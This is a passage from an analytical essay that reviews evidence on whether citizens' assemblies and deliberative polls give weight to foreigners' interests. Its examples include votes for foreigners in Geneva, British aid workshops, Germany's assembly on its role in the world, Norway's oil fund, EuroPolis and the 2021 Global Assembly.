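| Relevant values and facts, with positions after about 40 minutes | +0.1 | 8 percent |
| Introductions only, with no positions | −1.4 | 2 percent |

A fall of 1.4 is substantial, given that support averaged 6.3 at the start. It happened even though explicit opposition to foreigners' rights made up only 1 or 2 percent of contributions, however the moderator began. The groups that opened with introductions alone heard very little in favour of those rights, and they were the only groups whose factual knowledge did not improve.

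Baccaro and colleagues suspect conformity, because in these groups a student's change of opinion depended heavily on what the others had thought beforehand:

change in support = −8.8 + 1.14 × median starting view of the other members

A student whose companions had a median of 6 would drop by about 2 points. If their median were 7.7 she would not move, and if it were 9 she would rise by about 1.4 points. But conformity can't be the whole explanation, since people who move towards the middle of their group should leave its average roughly unchanged. The estimate also comes from only four groups, so one or two persuasive students could have produced much of the pattern.

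In Geneva, discussion did not raise support for foreigners' voting rights under any of the three openings, even with many foreigners present. Two of the openings produced no net change, and under those two, students learned more and gave more arguments for foreigners' rights. These results don't support Maier and Bächtiger's interpretation that people who consider this subject carefully generally turn against votes for foreigners.

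### Aid in a time of austerity

In *Understanding public attitudes to aid and development*, Glennie, Straw and Wild found a good deal of resistance to foreign aid at four British workshops in early 2012, even though aid ought to be an easier case because nobody has to decide who belongs. Two think tanks organised the workshops with support from development charities. The 77 participants, screened for middling views on aid, each attended for about three hours.

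Britain spent 0.57 percent of its national income on aid at the time, but fewer than 9 percent of those who answered the screening questions had put the figure below 1 percent. Learning the true figure changed some people's views, as it had in Philadelphia. One participant in Evesham asked "is that all?" and decided it was about right, while two others wanted more. Yet in every workshop somebody argued that charity begins at home, and people worried about waste. The researchers drew their conclusions from transcripts, so they have no before-and-after figures to compare with Philadelphia's.

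The claim that the public resists aid even after hearing what it costs rests mostly on a 2012 poll that involved no discussion. More than 65 percent of respondents wanted to cut aid after learning how much Britain spent per person. Aid spending may also sound larger as a sum in pounds than as half a percent of national income.

The workshops also differed from the Philadelphia poll in several ways, any of which could explain the weaker result. The poll involved 343 Americans, who had a whole weekend, a briefing document and competing experts. The British participants talked for the equivalent of an evening, prompted by pictures and a few figures.

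The economy probably mattered too. In 2006 and 2007, more than half of respondents to British government surveys thought the country spent too little on aid or on the UN's development goals. In a different survey in 2011, after the financial crisis, only 7 percent thought Britain spent too little on aid and 57 percent thought it spent too much. The government was cutting public spending at home while protecting the aid budget. Those cuts could turn people against aid without lowering w, because an extra pound does more good at home when services are shrinking.

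How participants pictured poor countries also made them less sympathetic. They tended to speak of the people there as passive and needy, and familiar fundraising images gave many the impression that little had changed since the Live Aid concerts of 1985. Participants responded better to reports of success. One person in Edinburgh said that hearing how far Brazil and Vietnam had reduced hunger had "given me hope".

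In a few remarks, participants came closer to the subject of imposed harm by bringing up slavery or blaming a soft drinks company for draining a reservoir in India. Glennie and colleagues note that the people who raised rich countries' part in causing poverty tended to have family links with developing countries, or to have travelled or worked in them. A randomly chosen panel may have few such members. Another participant in Edinburgh thought that sharing food fairly would lower living standards in the West, and that society would not accept this. That may well be right, but nobody held a vote on the question.

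### Do groups treat outsiders worse than individuals do?

Laboratory games give a more general reason for pessimism. When small teams play a prisoner's dilemma against other teams, they usually cooperate less than individuals playing against individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *Beyond the Group Mind*, a 2003 review of the experiments. The two main explanations are that people expect worse behaviour from a team than from a single person, and that team members can excuse selfishness by saying they were acting for the team. That excuse resembles the sense of duty to the nation that Baron and colleagues found among voters.

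Distrust matters less in a dictator game, in which one side divides some money and the other has to accept the result. This is closer to a decision about a reactor, because the people downwind have no say in it. But the findings for teams conflict. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui reported in 1997 that the more generous member of a pair tended to prevail. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that teams of three were more selfish than individuals, and that the most selfish member had the most influence.

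Most of the differences between a laboratory team and a mini-public should make the mini-public kinder to outsiders. Team members personally gain whatever they withhold from the other side, and they usually talk briefly, without a moderator or a briefing. Members of a mini-public receive the same payment whatever they recommend, hear from experts who disagree, and have to explain their views to people outside their own circle. But members of a national mini-public still gain a little from cheaper electricity, and the group, like a laboratory team, normally includes no outsiders.

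The Finnish opponents of immigration who talked only among themselves come closest to a test. They were wary of outsiders, yet they did not become harsher. The moderators and rules may have prevented this, but every group in the experiment had both, so it cannot show what would have happened without them.

### Conditions that may widen concern

The best-supported condition for widening concern is that someone in the room argues for the outsiders and gives reasons. In Finland, opponents of immigration moved furthest when supporters sat at the same table. In Geneva, support dropped where students heard the fewest arguments in favour. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts of a 2021 online poll of 617 participants from American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. They found that groups moved towards a proposal when more of what their members said supported it, and that the link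 was stronger when speakers justified their views. Even participants who did not speak on a proposal tended to move. These findings are correlations, and the proposals were about political reform, climate and the economy, not about foreigners.

If this condition matters, a panel's small groups may often fail to meet it by chance. Suppose one South Korean in ten would bring up the danger to Japan unprompted. A randomly drawn group of nine would then have a 39 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 9) of containing no such person. If only one in fifty would bring it up, the chance is 83 percent. The true share is unknown, but the surveys in which almost nobody volunteered global inequality as a concern suggest it could be low.

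The kind of question probably matters too, though this is more speculative. Concern seems to widen more readily when people discuss how to treat outsiders than when they discuss whether outsiders should share in power. But both experiments on voting rights were very short, so lack of time could be the cause instead. Time can't explain everything, because the Finns talked for about as long as the British. Organisers could separate the two explanations by giving one panel a full weekend to discuss votes for foreigners and another panel 75 minutes to discuss refugees.

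A third conjecture is that concern widens when participants learn that the cost at home is smaller than they had thought, and stalls when they are already suffering from that cost. Learning the size of the aid budget widened concern in Philadelphia, while cuts to services may have stalled it in Britain. On this view, the Korean panel of 2017 was less likely to widen its concern because participants could easily see the money and jobs at stake but not the danger to Japan.

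## What have national assemblies on climate and foreign policy said about people abroad?

Of the subjects that national citizens' assemblies have discussed, climate change comes closest to the Korean reactor decision. A country burns fuel for its own benefit, but the carbon dioxide warms the whole world, so most of the people it harms live elsewhere and had no say. Organisers have usually asked citizens about climate change without mentioning those people:

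| Assembly | What the organisers asked, in short |
|---|---|
| Ireland, 2017 | How can the state make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change? |
| France, 2019–20 | How can France cut its emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice? |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | How should the country reach net zero emissions by 2050? |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | How should Scotland change to tackle the climate emergency effectively and fairly? |
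| Germany, 2021 | How can climate policy be good for us, our environment and our country? |

The questions put to the French and Scottish assemblies mention justice or fairness without specifying for whom. British and Irish members mostly applied fairness to people in their own countries. British members put "fairness within the UK, including for the most vulnerable" second in their list of guiding principles. In Ireland, 80 percent of members said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, but they wanted to spare the poorest households, those that receive help with fuel bills.

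Fairness within a country can conflict with fairness between countries. If sparing poor Irish households from the tax means that Ireland emits more, most of the people harmed live abroad, and many of them are poorer than anyone in Ireland. If members notice this conflict, they could avoid it by taxing rich households more heavily.

A national target can also hide harm abroad. Britain's target covers emissions released in Britain, not those from making the goods it imports. If a British steelworks closes and its customers buy the same steel from a foreign works that emits as much, Britain gets closer to its target but global emissions don't fall. Assembly members who have to explain how to meet the target have little reason to discuss the foreign steel. The French members did look beyond France once, when they asked for the EU's trade agreement with Canada to be renegotiated to fit the Paris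 climate goals. Another British assembly had an international remit from the start, because its organisers asked how trade policy should respond to climate change. According to Participedia, around 20 to 30 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions are associated with international trade, so a purely domestic remit can leave out a large share of emissions.

The way organisers present the subject may matter as much as the target. According to *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a review by the British research centre CAST, assemblies have typically treated climate change as a technical problem for experts to solve, which risks sidelining deeper reflection. Members who spend their time comparing heat pumps with hydrogen boilers may never ask whom the emissions hurt. In *Citizens' Assemblies and the International Response on Climate Displacement*, Smieszek observes that climate assemblies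 do not always prioritise people forced from their homes by climate change, although the declaration of the 2021 Global Assembly, whose members came from many countries, did mention climate displacement.

### Does silence about foreigners mean indifference?

Someone who cares only about her compatriots has little reason to want her country to cut emissions on its own. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does €100 of damage worldwide, and that her country suffers 1 percent of it. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If she gives foreigners a weight of w, avoiding a tonne is worth this much to her:

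€1 + €99 × w

She would pay no more than €1 a tonne with a w of 0, about €11 with a w of 0.1, and about €60 with a w of 0.6. If she accepts a cost of €50 a tonne purely to prevent climate damage, her w must be about 0.5 or higher. So assembly members who vote for expensive emissions cuts at home may be doing a great deal for people abroad, even if they don't mention them.

But they may also hope that other countries will follow. If a member expects each tonne her country cuts to persuade others to cut 50 more, she expects her country to avoid €51 of damage, and she would pay €50 even with a w of 0. The Irish question, which was about becoming a leader, encourages this reasoning. Other members may want cleaner air and warmer houses, or may not realise how little of the climate benefit stays at home.

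We therefore can't infer much about citizens' concern for foreigners from either the silence or the cuts. Their answers to questions about the rest of the world are more useful.

### Germany's role in the world

In June 2020 the Council of Elders of the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed that a citizens' assembly discuss Germany's role in the world. The assembly met online for 50 hours between 13 January and 20 February 2021. It began with 169 members, all German citizens aged 16 or over, and ended with 152. According to Bürgerrat's *Germany's Role in the World* (2021), the assembly's own report, the organisers divided the members at random into five groups, on trade, the European Union, peace and security, democracy, and sustainable development. Each group heard experts and drafted recommendations, and the whole assembly voted on these on the last day.

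Members spent some time on what kind of country Germany should try to be. Many liked the idea of a role model, but others worried that this would put Germany on a pedestal. They settled on a "fair partner and mediator" that might become a role model if it lived up to its own standards. Their guiding principle commits Germany to sustainability, climate protection, human rights, the rule of law, peace and security around the world. These are the votes that bear most directly on people abroad:

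| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The guiding principle | 140 | 4 |
| Take economically weaker countries' interests into account in trade | 127 | 17 |
| Support free trade and the removal of trade barriers | 122 | 19 |
| Pass a law making companies meet social, environmental and human rights standards in their supply chains | 135 | 7 |
| Apply that law to as many companies as possible | 129 | 13 |
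| Reduce the number of refugees by tackling the causes of flight | 140 | 6 |
| Support an EU resettlement programme to end inhumane conditions in border camps | 134 | 11 |
| Go ahead with willing EU states if the EU can't agree on migration | 120 | 25 |
| Put climate protection, clean water and world hunger at the centre of policy, acting also in other countries' interests | 139 | 8 |
| Write sustainability into the constitution and create a ministry for it | 116 | 31 |

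The supply chain law is the most relevant of these to imposed harm. When Germans buy cheap clothes from a dangerous factory, they benefit from a risk to people in another country, much as South Koreans benefit from a reactor upwind of Japan. Members wanted the law to restrain their own country's companies and to cover everything produced or sold in Germany.

The votes on migration are harder to interpret. Members called it "outrageous" that the EU was violating human rights at its borders, which is strong language for a document that nearly everyone had to accept. But they didn't specify how many refugees Germany should take. The group on the EU also wanted to distribute refugees more fairly among member states, which could mean fewer for Germany. Tackling the reasons people flee won slightly more votes than resettlement did, but it might appeal both to those who want to end suffering abroad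 and to those who want fewer foreigners at home.

Members also treated some foreign countries differently from others. By 117 votes to 25, they recommended a partnership with Russia, because of Germany's "historical responsibility" and the two countries' cultural ties. In Fabre's surveys, only a minority of people in rich countries accepted a historical responsibility towards poorer ones. Germans may find responsibility for the Second World War easier to accept than responsibility for harm done through trade or emissions, because they learn about the war at school and the harm was recent and undeniable.

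### What would it have cost?

To get members to think about sacrifice, the organisers asked the groups on trade and on sustainable development what Germans were willing "to give or to give up". They also asked the trade group how much more consumers would pay for goods made under stricter standards. Several groups discussed possible sacrifices in the notes under their recommendations. The group on sustainable development suggested raising development aid to, for example, 2 percent of national income. It accepted that food prices might rise and that Germany might lose some of its lead in green technology. The group on democracy wrote that Germans must accept higher prices if better working conditions abroad make goods more expensive.

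But the full assembly voted only on the headline sentences, which don't state what the proposals would cost. The closest any headline came to a sacrifice was a call to end "the continuous growth paradigm", which passed by 131 votes to 15. The aid figure came from one group of about 30 people. It appeared under the proposal for a sustainability ministry, which drew 31 votes against. Only one other proposal drew as many.

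A column by the German Development Institute (2021) presented the 2 percent as something the citizens' council wanted. A majority of the council might have supported it, but the members were not asked. According to the column, Germany was then giving 0.6 percent, so the increase would have taken aid from about €6 to €20 of every €1,000 the country earned.

A proposal is much easier to support when nobody tells members what their compatriots would lose. Suppose a member gives foreigners' interests a weight of w relative to her compatriots' interests. She should say yes when w × B is greater than C, where B is the benefit to foreigners and C is the loss to her compatriots. If nobody tells her what C is, she can imagine it small enough to say yes whether her w is 0.6 or 0.01. The German votes are therefore good evidence that few members had a w of 0, but they don't help us tell a small weight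 from a large one.

The size of the majorities adds little evidence because, as Bürgerrat explains, the groups generally put forward only proposals that seemed able to win a majority. They were likely to drop anything that would have divided the assembly, such as a specific number of refugees or a tax to pay for aid, before the vote. Organisers could have learned more by holding votes on the same aid proposal at 0.6, 1 and 2 percent of national income, and naming the tax or spending cut that would pay for each.

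### Who came, who paid and who spoke

Perhaps the members already cared more about the world than other Germans did. Kirby, Freier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation des Bürgerrats Deutschlands Rolle in der Welt*, surveyed the members before and after the assembly, interviewed some of them, and observed the discussions. They found that members were more educated and more politically active than the public:

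| | Assembly | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Left school with the lowest secondary certificate | 10 percent | 29 percent |
| Eligible to vote in 2017 but didn't | 6 percent | 24 percent |
| Belong to a political party | 6 percent | about 2 percent |

Members were also greener, and far fewer of them supported the AfD, a right-wing party that opposes immigration. Before the first meeting, about 46 percent placed themselves left of centre and 9 percent right of centre. These differences probably affected their views on foreigners, since left-leaning people and graduates showed little or no favouritism in the Italian donation experiment.

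Self-selection could explain the majority for resettlement only if many opponents never join such assemblies. Resettlement won 92 percent of the votes cast. If the people who never join would all vote against it, and everyone else would vote as the members did, the missing opponents would have to make up about 46 percent of the public to bring support below half. But the organisers sent 4,352 invitations to fill 169 places, and those who declined could differ from the members in ways that no survey recorded. Self-selection can more easily explain why Kirby and colleagues saw little conflict in the debates, where progressive views dominated.

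Some members may also have held back views they expected others to disapprove of. One insisted on not being a right-wing populist before saying that the EU should control its borders more strictly. Another spoke of daring to say that foreigners who commit crimes should be put on a plane home. Kirby and colleagues regard the pressure to give socially acceptable answers as a serious challenge for assemblies. They also found a wide range of opinions on the assembly's online platform, especially towards the end and afterwards, and one member thought the tone there was much rougher than in the video meetings. A panel's final vote may therefore overstate how much its members care about foreigners, although Romano and colleagues found that being watched did not reduce favouritism in their game.

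The evidence that funders shaped the result is weaker. Private foundations and donors paid most of the €1.85 million cost, and they included the Robert Bosch Stiftung and the Open Society Foundations, which many people would expect to favour international cooperation. But parliament chose the topic, and members of all its parties helped develop the agenda, along with experts, ministries and randomly selected citizens. A survey of 2,502 Germans also informed the agenda. The evaluators were independent of the organisers but advised them four times before and during the assembly, so they were partly assessing a process they had helped to improve.

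The experts probably mattered more. Some members complained that discussion started straight after each talk, so that many expert opinions went directly into the recommendations. Gerald Knaus, the founder of a think tank, argued forcefully for a resettlement programme, and the assembly recommended one. A speaker from the Catholic aid organisation Misereor wanted an ambitious supply chain law, and the assembly recommended that too.

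But members did not simply repeat what they heard. The historian Timothy Garton Ash proposed that Germany act like a midfielder who passes the ball and lets others score. Members liked the image at first but later preferred to see Germany as a partner and mediator. The speakers on migration included a law professor who had represented the AfD in court and who warned against "mass migration" from Africa. The trade group heard from the carmaker Daimler and the main industry federation as well as from aid organisations. On migration and trade, members heard both sides and mostly agreed with the one that wanted to do more for foreigners.

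The discussions often lacked real disagreement, though. IASS's *Top Marks for Citizens' Assembly on Germany's Role in the World* (2021), a summary by one of the two institutes behind the evaluation, attributes this partly to the breadth of the topic and recommends more specific dilemmas. Of the members surveyed, 74 percent also felt under heavy time pressure. A panel deciding whether to accept a particular risk to a particular country would at least have a specific dilemma to debate.

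We also can't tell how far deliberation changed anyone's mind. Nearly 70 percent of those surveyed said they had changed their opinion on at least some foreign policy questions, and 44 percent said it had become more important to them that Germany take an active part in fighting world hunger. But these are members' own recollections, and there was no control group. Fewer people answered the later surveys than the first, and those who lost interest may have changed their views less.

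### Norway and the price of helping

The Norwegian assembly of 2025 recommended setting aside a percentage of the country's oil fund for investments in developing countries "where we accept higher risk and lower returns". Its members included a sacrifice in their proposal, which the German members did not do.

But they didn't say how large the sacrifice should be. The fund was worth $1.8 trillion, according to Reuters. If Norway set aside 1 percent of it and earned 2 percentage points less on that money, it would lose $360 million a year. If it set aside 10 percent, it would lose $3.6 billion. The government can spend up to 3 percent of the fund's value each year (demnext, 2025, *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations*). That comes to $54 billion, so the loss could range from under 1 percent of the available money to about 7 percent, or more if Norway set aside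 more than 10 percent of the fund.

More demanding proposals seem to have won less support. Future Assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025) lists proposals that won a majority but missed the 75 percent needed for a formal recommendation. One would have lowered the return that the fund has to earn on sustainable investments in general, but it also included avoiding arms and fossil fuels, so some members may have objected to that instead. A proposal on domestic spending allows a clearer comparison. A "drastic" increase in spending on renewable energy and sustainable innovation won 70.2 percent support, and the proposal passed the threshold after members removed the word "drastic".

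Members also didn't have to balance a budget. They recommended helping developing countries and spending more on Norwegian infrastructure, research and defence, so we can't tell from their votes which of these they would give up first. The universalism survey avoided this problem by having people divide a fixed sum, and organisers could have assembly members do the same with the money from an oil fund.

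Members gave both moral and self-interested reasons for using Norway's money and influence to help the world. They called it "simply the decent thing to do", and thought investment in other countries was important even when it brought Norway no immediate benefit. They also argued that it would reduce migration pressure, strengthen Norway's security and, in some cases, earn a profit. Several of these arguments would persuade even a member who gave no weight to people abroad.

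Political self-selection is a less likely explanation in Norway than in Germany. The organisers invited 40,000 people, and 3,785 signed up. They chose 66 of these to match the population on several criteria, including how they had voted in 2021. Conservative voters were slightly overrepresented and Socialist Left voters slightly underrepresented. But a conservative who volunteers to discuss how Norway can benefit the world may care more about the world than the average conservative does.

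The commissioning organisations deserve more suspicion here because they wrote the remit and included Save the Children, Norwegian Church Aid and Caritas, which all work to help people abroad. Future Assembly states that they had no influence on what information members received, yet it also lists female farmers from Zambia, provided through Norwegian Church Aid, among the witnesses. The speakers included the director of Norfund, the state's fund for investing in developing countries, and members went on to recommend expanding Norfund's work. A critic could fairly say that aid organisations asked a question about helping the world and got the answer they wanted, though this doesn't make the members' advice wrong.

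### How much depends on the question

The German and Norwegian members said a lot about people abroad once someone asked them. This suggests that when members of a climate assembly leave out people abroad, the assembly's remit is at least part of the reason.

The comparison is far from conclusive, because the assemblies differed in their members, experts, subjects and dates. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Someone told that Norway is one of the world's richest countries, and then asked how it can benefit the world, will probably not answer that it shouldn't. So a broad remit could make members look more concerned about people abroad than they are, and a narrow one could make them look less concerned.

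A cleaner test would randomly assign members to two or more panels on the same policy. Organisers would ask some panels how to meet a national target, and the others how to meet it while taking account of people in other countries. All the panels would hear the same experts and see the same figures, including those on harm abroad. If only the panels with the broader question discussed foreigners, the remit would explain why the others did not. If their recommendations also protected foreigners more, despite a stated loss to compatriots, the remit would affect what members recommend as well as what they discuss.

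Even when an assembly's remit mentions the world, its members may not discuss people abroad on every subject. The Norwegian members recommended responsible regulation of artificial intelligence, but filed the proposal under "A stronger Norway". They warned about fake news and propaganda, and hoped AI would streamline the bureaucracy and improve schools, but they didn't mention that an AI system might harm people in other countries.

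## Does it help to bring foreigners, or people speaking for them, into the room?

A South Korean panel on a reactor could help its members keep people in Japan in mind in at least three ways. It could give Japanese people seats, invite some of them to testify, or ask a few of its own members to speak for them. Organisers elsewhere have tried versions of all three. Mixed panels have sometimes become more sympathetic to outsiders, but nobody has shown that the foreigners' presence caused this. At least one panel member kept quiet about a harm from abroad to avoid offending a foreigner.

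### Europeans deliberating together

The EU-wide poll of 2009, known as EuroPolis, brought 348 people from across the European Union to a hotel outside Brussels for three days. They discussed climate change and immigration from outside the EU, each speaking their own language through interpreters. Sanders compares them with 729 people who answered the same questions in April and August but did not deliberate. All the scales run from 0 to 10:

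| Attitude | April | On arrival | End of the event | August | Control group, April to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 |
| Fight climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 |
| Feel European | 7.11 | not asked | not asked | 7.53 | 6.76 to 6.83 |

Participants became slightly more favourable to immigrants, while the control group hardly changed. On climate, the control group's views also shifted, about half as much as the participants' did. After allowing for differences in starting views, education and politics, Sanders estimates the effect of taking part at just under 0.4 points on each subject.

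Most of the change on immigration happened when the participants were not together. Their average rose by 0.09 before they arrived, by 0.08 during the event and by 0.15 in the two months after it. On climate, their average rose by 0.42 before they met the foreign participants. Perhaps people thought harder about the subject because they knew whom they were about to meet, but they had also received briefing materials, and a European election campaign was under way.

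We can't tell from the control group whether meeting foreigners caused the changes, because its members neither met foreigners nor deliberated. Sanders tested five explanations for them, including greater knowledge, pressure to conform and the quality of the discussion, and found none satisfactory, but did not test the effect of meeting foreigners. To test that, organisers would have to run the same event with some groups drawn from a single country and others from many.

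The foreigners in the room at EuroPolis were also not the people under discussion. A Pole and a Spaniard debating immigration from Africa are on the same side of the border in question. EuroPolis was therefore more like a Korean panel with Japanese members discussing migrants from Vietnam than the same panel discussing a reactor.

Participants felt more European afterwards and thought better of the EU, but they were not noticeably more willing to give up national control. When Sanders counted how many of four policy areas they wanted the EU to decide, the average rose only from 1.58 to 1.64, which could be chance. Even the warmer feelings may not be typical, since an earlier EU-wide poll produced no such change in attitudes to the EU.

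Smets and Isernia's *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change* concludes from the same event that deliberation strengthened people's existing leanings on immigration, whereas their beliefs about climate change and the EU became more nuanced. This is compatible with a rise in average sympathy for immigrants, if people who were already sympathetic moved further than the others. A mixed panel could therefore become more sympathetic to outsiders on average while also becoming more divided about them.

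Two national experiments come closer to including the people under discussion. In Finland, opponents of immigration became more tolerant when their group happened to include an immigrant. But immigrants probably sat mostly with other supporters of immigration, so the effect of their presence is hard to separate from the effect of those supporters' arguments. Including the affected people also doesn't guarantee that anyone argues their case. In Geneva, support for giving foreigners the vote did not rise noticeably, although nearly half of the students taking part were foreigners.

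### A hundred people from 49 countries

The Global Assembly of 2021 went much further than EuroPolis, asking 100 people from around the world how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". A lottery weighted towards populous areas picked 100 points on the map. Local organisations found four to six candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose one, so that together the members resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and opinion on climate change. China and India had 18 members each, and the United States had five.

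The members met online for 68 hours over about three months and wrote a declaration. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they presented it on 1 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They then revised it and approved the final version by majority vote in December.

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the process through surveys, transcripts, observation and 48 interviews. They were not wholly independent, since Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and her research centre was a founding partner, but they were still quite critical. They found, for example, that the lottery was less random than it sounds. Local organisers were supposed to recruit people at least two steps removed from them, but some recruited friends or people they knew from language courses. Several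 had good reasons. The pandemic ruled out knocking on doors, and one organiser in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

Members talked about harm that crosses borders. One from Asia said that rich countries live well by using the resources and factories of poorer ones. Another, from Latin America, criticised governments that let foreign companies damage the environment. Even a North American said that "the wealthiest countries bear the greatest responsibility" for acting. However, the briefing and several speakers had covered colonialism and unequal emissions, so the remarks may owe as much to that material as to the presence of members from other countries.

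On another occasion, the presence of a Chinese member seems to have prevented the conversation. A member from Southeast Asia lived on an island with a Chinese-owned coal power plant and wanted to raise it, but said nothing for fear of hurting the feelings of the Chinese member in the same small group. This closely resembles the reactor case, since a company from one country was running a plant that worried people in another. For once, people from both countries were in the same discussion, but the plant never came up. A panel of Southeast Asians alone might well have discussed it.

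This member may not have been the only one holding back. Morán, Stasiak and colleagues report in *Global facilitation revisited* that 55 percent of the 70 members who answered a final survey thought only a few others held views different from their own, and another 21 percent thought nobody did. Yet the organisers had deliberately recruited 32 people who did not regard climate change as a global crisis. Curato and colleagues found no denial of climate change in the discussions they analysed. Some of the doubters may have changed their minds, and many members said they had known too little at the start to answer the recruiters' question properly. But members described their groups with words such as "harmony, understanding, and love", and people who value harmony that much may not report their disagreements.

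So members did not visibly become more committed to their own country's interests when they met people from many other countries. We can't conclude that they became less committed, because they rarely had to defend those interests against anyone.

### Who set the agenda?

About 85 percent of the members came from outside Europe, North America and other rich regions. For many of them, the pressing problem is coping with floods and droughts that are already happening. But members spent much more time on cutting emissions than on adapting to a hotter climate. The expert committee that advised on the briefing had the same priorities, and it had chosen to focus on what countries could do within five years.

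Members also learned more from the experts than from one another. Many thought of the assembly as a school, with the moderators as teachers and the other members as classmates. One member from central Africa trusted only what the experts and moderators said. Foreigners in the room can change minds through what they know only if members treat them as knowledgeable.

Recruiting members from around the world didn't ensure that they discussed trade-offs either. One of the declaration's main recommendations concerned ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, which a campaigner had urged members to treat as a crime. Curato and colleagues observed that members justified the recommendation by broad principles such as fairness, without examining closely how it would work. Members also chose the most ambitious path for cutting emissions, with little discussion of what they would have to give up for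 it. The Germans who discussed their country's role in the world voted in much the same way, on headline proposals that didn't state the trade-offs.

### Hearing from the people affected

Hearing testimony from foreigners is easier than making them members, and a national panel can do it without changing who votes. The Norwegian assembly did this with the Zambian farmers. The Global Assembly showed recorded talks, including one by a politician from the Cook Islands about the effect of climate change on women's livelihoods. It also asked members to make videos about how the crisis had affected their lives. Some of these included music and dance, and Curato and colleagues thought they had "a powerful impact on small-group deliberations".

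None of these assemblies isolated the effect of the testimony. The Norwegians might have recommended investing in developing countries even if they hadn't heard from the farmers, since they had already been instructed to think about the world. The evaluators had the impression that the videos made an impact, but there were no similar groups that hadn't seen the videos for comparison.

Related experiments give mixed evidence. Americans gave more to international charities after reading a few sentences about the world's needs, so a witness might help merely by reminding a panel of people abroad. But Kogut and Ritov found that identified victims attract extra generosity only when they are compatriots. If the same is true of panels, a Korean panel that heard from one Japanese mother and one Korean welder about to lose his job might be moved mainly by the welder.

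One witness can help panel members imagine what evacuation would be like, but her story may also make the harm seem smaller, because members are then thinking about one household instead of millions of people.

Organisers could test the effect of testimony fairly easily. Half the panel would hear a resident of western Japan describe what she stands to lose, and the other half would get the same information from an expert. Both halves would hear the same Korean workers. If members who heard the resident later counted fewer foreigners as equal to one compatriot, her testimony would have raised their w, not just their knowledge. She should also be available for questions. When a member of the Global Assembly wanted to know why the speaker from the Cook Islands had mentioned only women who make crafts, nobody could answer because the talk was a recording.

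### Asking members to speak for the absent

The third approach does not require foreigners to take part. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others developed its best-known version, Future Design, in Japan. They ask some participants to speak for people who are not yet born.

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the Future*, tested whether it helps to have someone speak for absent people. In their game, groups of three made decisions one after another. Each group could take a larger sum of money, which left less for later groups, or a smaller sum, which did not. Only 28 percent of ordinary groups chose the smaller sum, but 60 percent did when the researchers asked one member to represent the later groups.

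That is a large effect for a simple instruction, and two features of the experiment make it relevant to foreigners. The choice involved a real sacrifice, which most questions about harm abroad do not. The people who benefited were also other living participants, rather than actual future generations, and the group would never bargain with them. In that respect they were like the people downwind of a reactor.

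The effect would probably be smaller in a national panel. One member in three is hard to ignore, but the Korean discussion groups had nine or ten members. The later groups in the game were also much like the earlier ones, so nobody had to overcome a preference for compatriots.

Even so, assigning the role to a speaker in every group would ensure that someone always has the job of raising the danger to Japan. Without an assigned speaker, a small group drawn by lot may contain nobody who would bring it up unprompted.

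### Why future compatriots are a poor substitute for foreigners

The Japanese results may not show that role-taking would work for foreigners too, because concern for their own country may lead people both to care about future compatriots and to neglect foreigners. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, for example, organisers asked some residents to deliberate as though they were living in 2060. Those residents were still speaking for their own town, so they did not have to take the perspective of anyone outside Japan.

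The two concerns can even conflict. Someone speaking for the South Koreans of 2060 might want the reactor because it would give them cheaper electricity and a more stable climate. She would also worry about contaminated land in Korea, but her role would not require her to consider Japan. A panel could therefore protect future Koreans by moving the danger towards people in another country.

Speaking for foreigners could also be harder than speaking for future people, because some countries are rivals. A South Korean asked to speak for North Koreans, for example, might feel disloyal because of the war between the two countries. But living foreigners, unlike future people, can tell a speaker that she has misunderstood them, which makes it harder to justify using a substitute instead of including them.

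### Token seats, poor translation and mistaken proxies

Critics can fairly say that a few foreign seats would be only symbolic. If a panel of 100 included five Japanese members and met in groups of ten, at least half of the groups would have no Japanese member, and the five could never win a vote on their own. Organisers could rotate them between groups, or let them question the experts, so that every member at least heard from them. Organisers could also add more foreign seats, but it is not obvious how many. If seats were allocated in proportion to the number of people the average Kori 3 fire would displace in each country, a panel of 100 would have 52 members from Japan, 36 from South Korea, seven from North Korea and five from China. Few South Koreans would accept a minority of seats on a panel about their own electricity.

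Allocating seats by population, by contrast, can leave out the people most affected. The lottery for the Global Assembly happened to miss Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change. Curato and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people a decision affects most deeply.

Members who have seats may still not have an equal say. The Global Assembly worked in English, and 64 percent of its members needed a translator. Some translators reduced a long, personal account to one sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that the man translating for a Hindi speaker was giving opinions that were not the speaker's. Several members found it intimidating not to speak English, and said English speakers seemed more confident and tended to dominate.

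Taking part was also far harder for some people than for others, though everyone received the same $600. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator and an internet connection, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

Most of this is a matter of money and planning. EuroPolis had simultaneous interpreters, and a panel with two or three languages could afford good ones. Curato and colleagues recommend better training for translators and more time. They also suggest holding some discussions among people who speak the same or similar languages. That would help members express themselves, but it would often put compatriots back together, undoing some of the mixing. A panel could do both by having members work out their concerns in these groups before taking them to a mixed one.

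A different remedy is needed when members keep quiet out of politeness. Organisers could ask every member to write down, anonymously, any harm that another country represented in the room does to their own. A moderator would then read the list aloud. This would have let the member from Southeast Asia raise a harm without giving offence.

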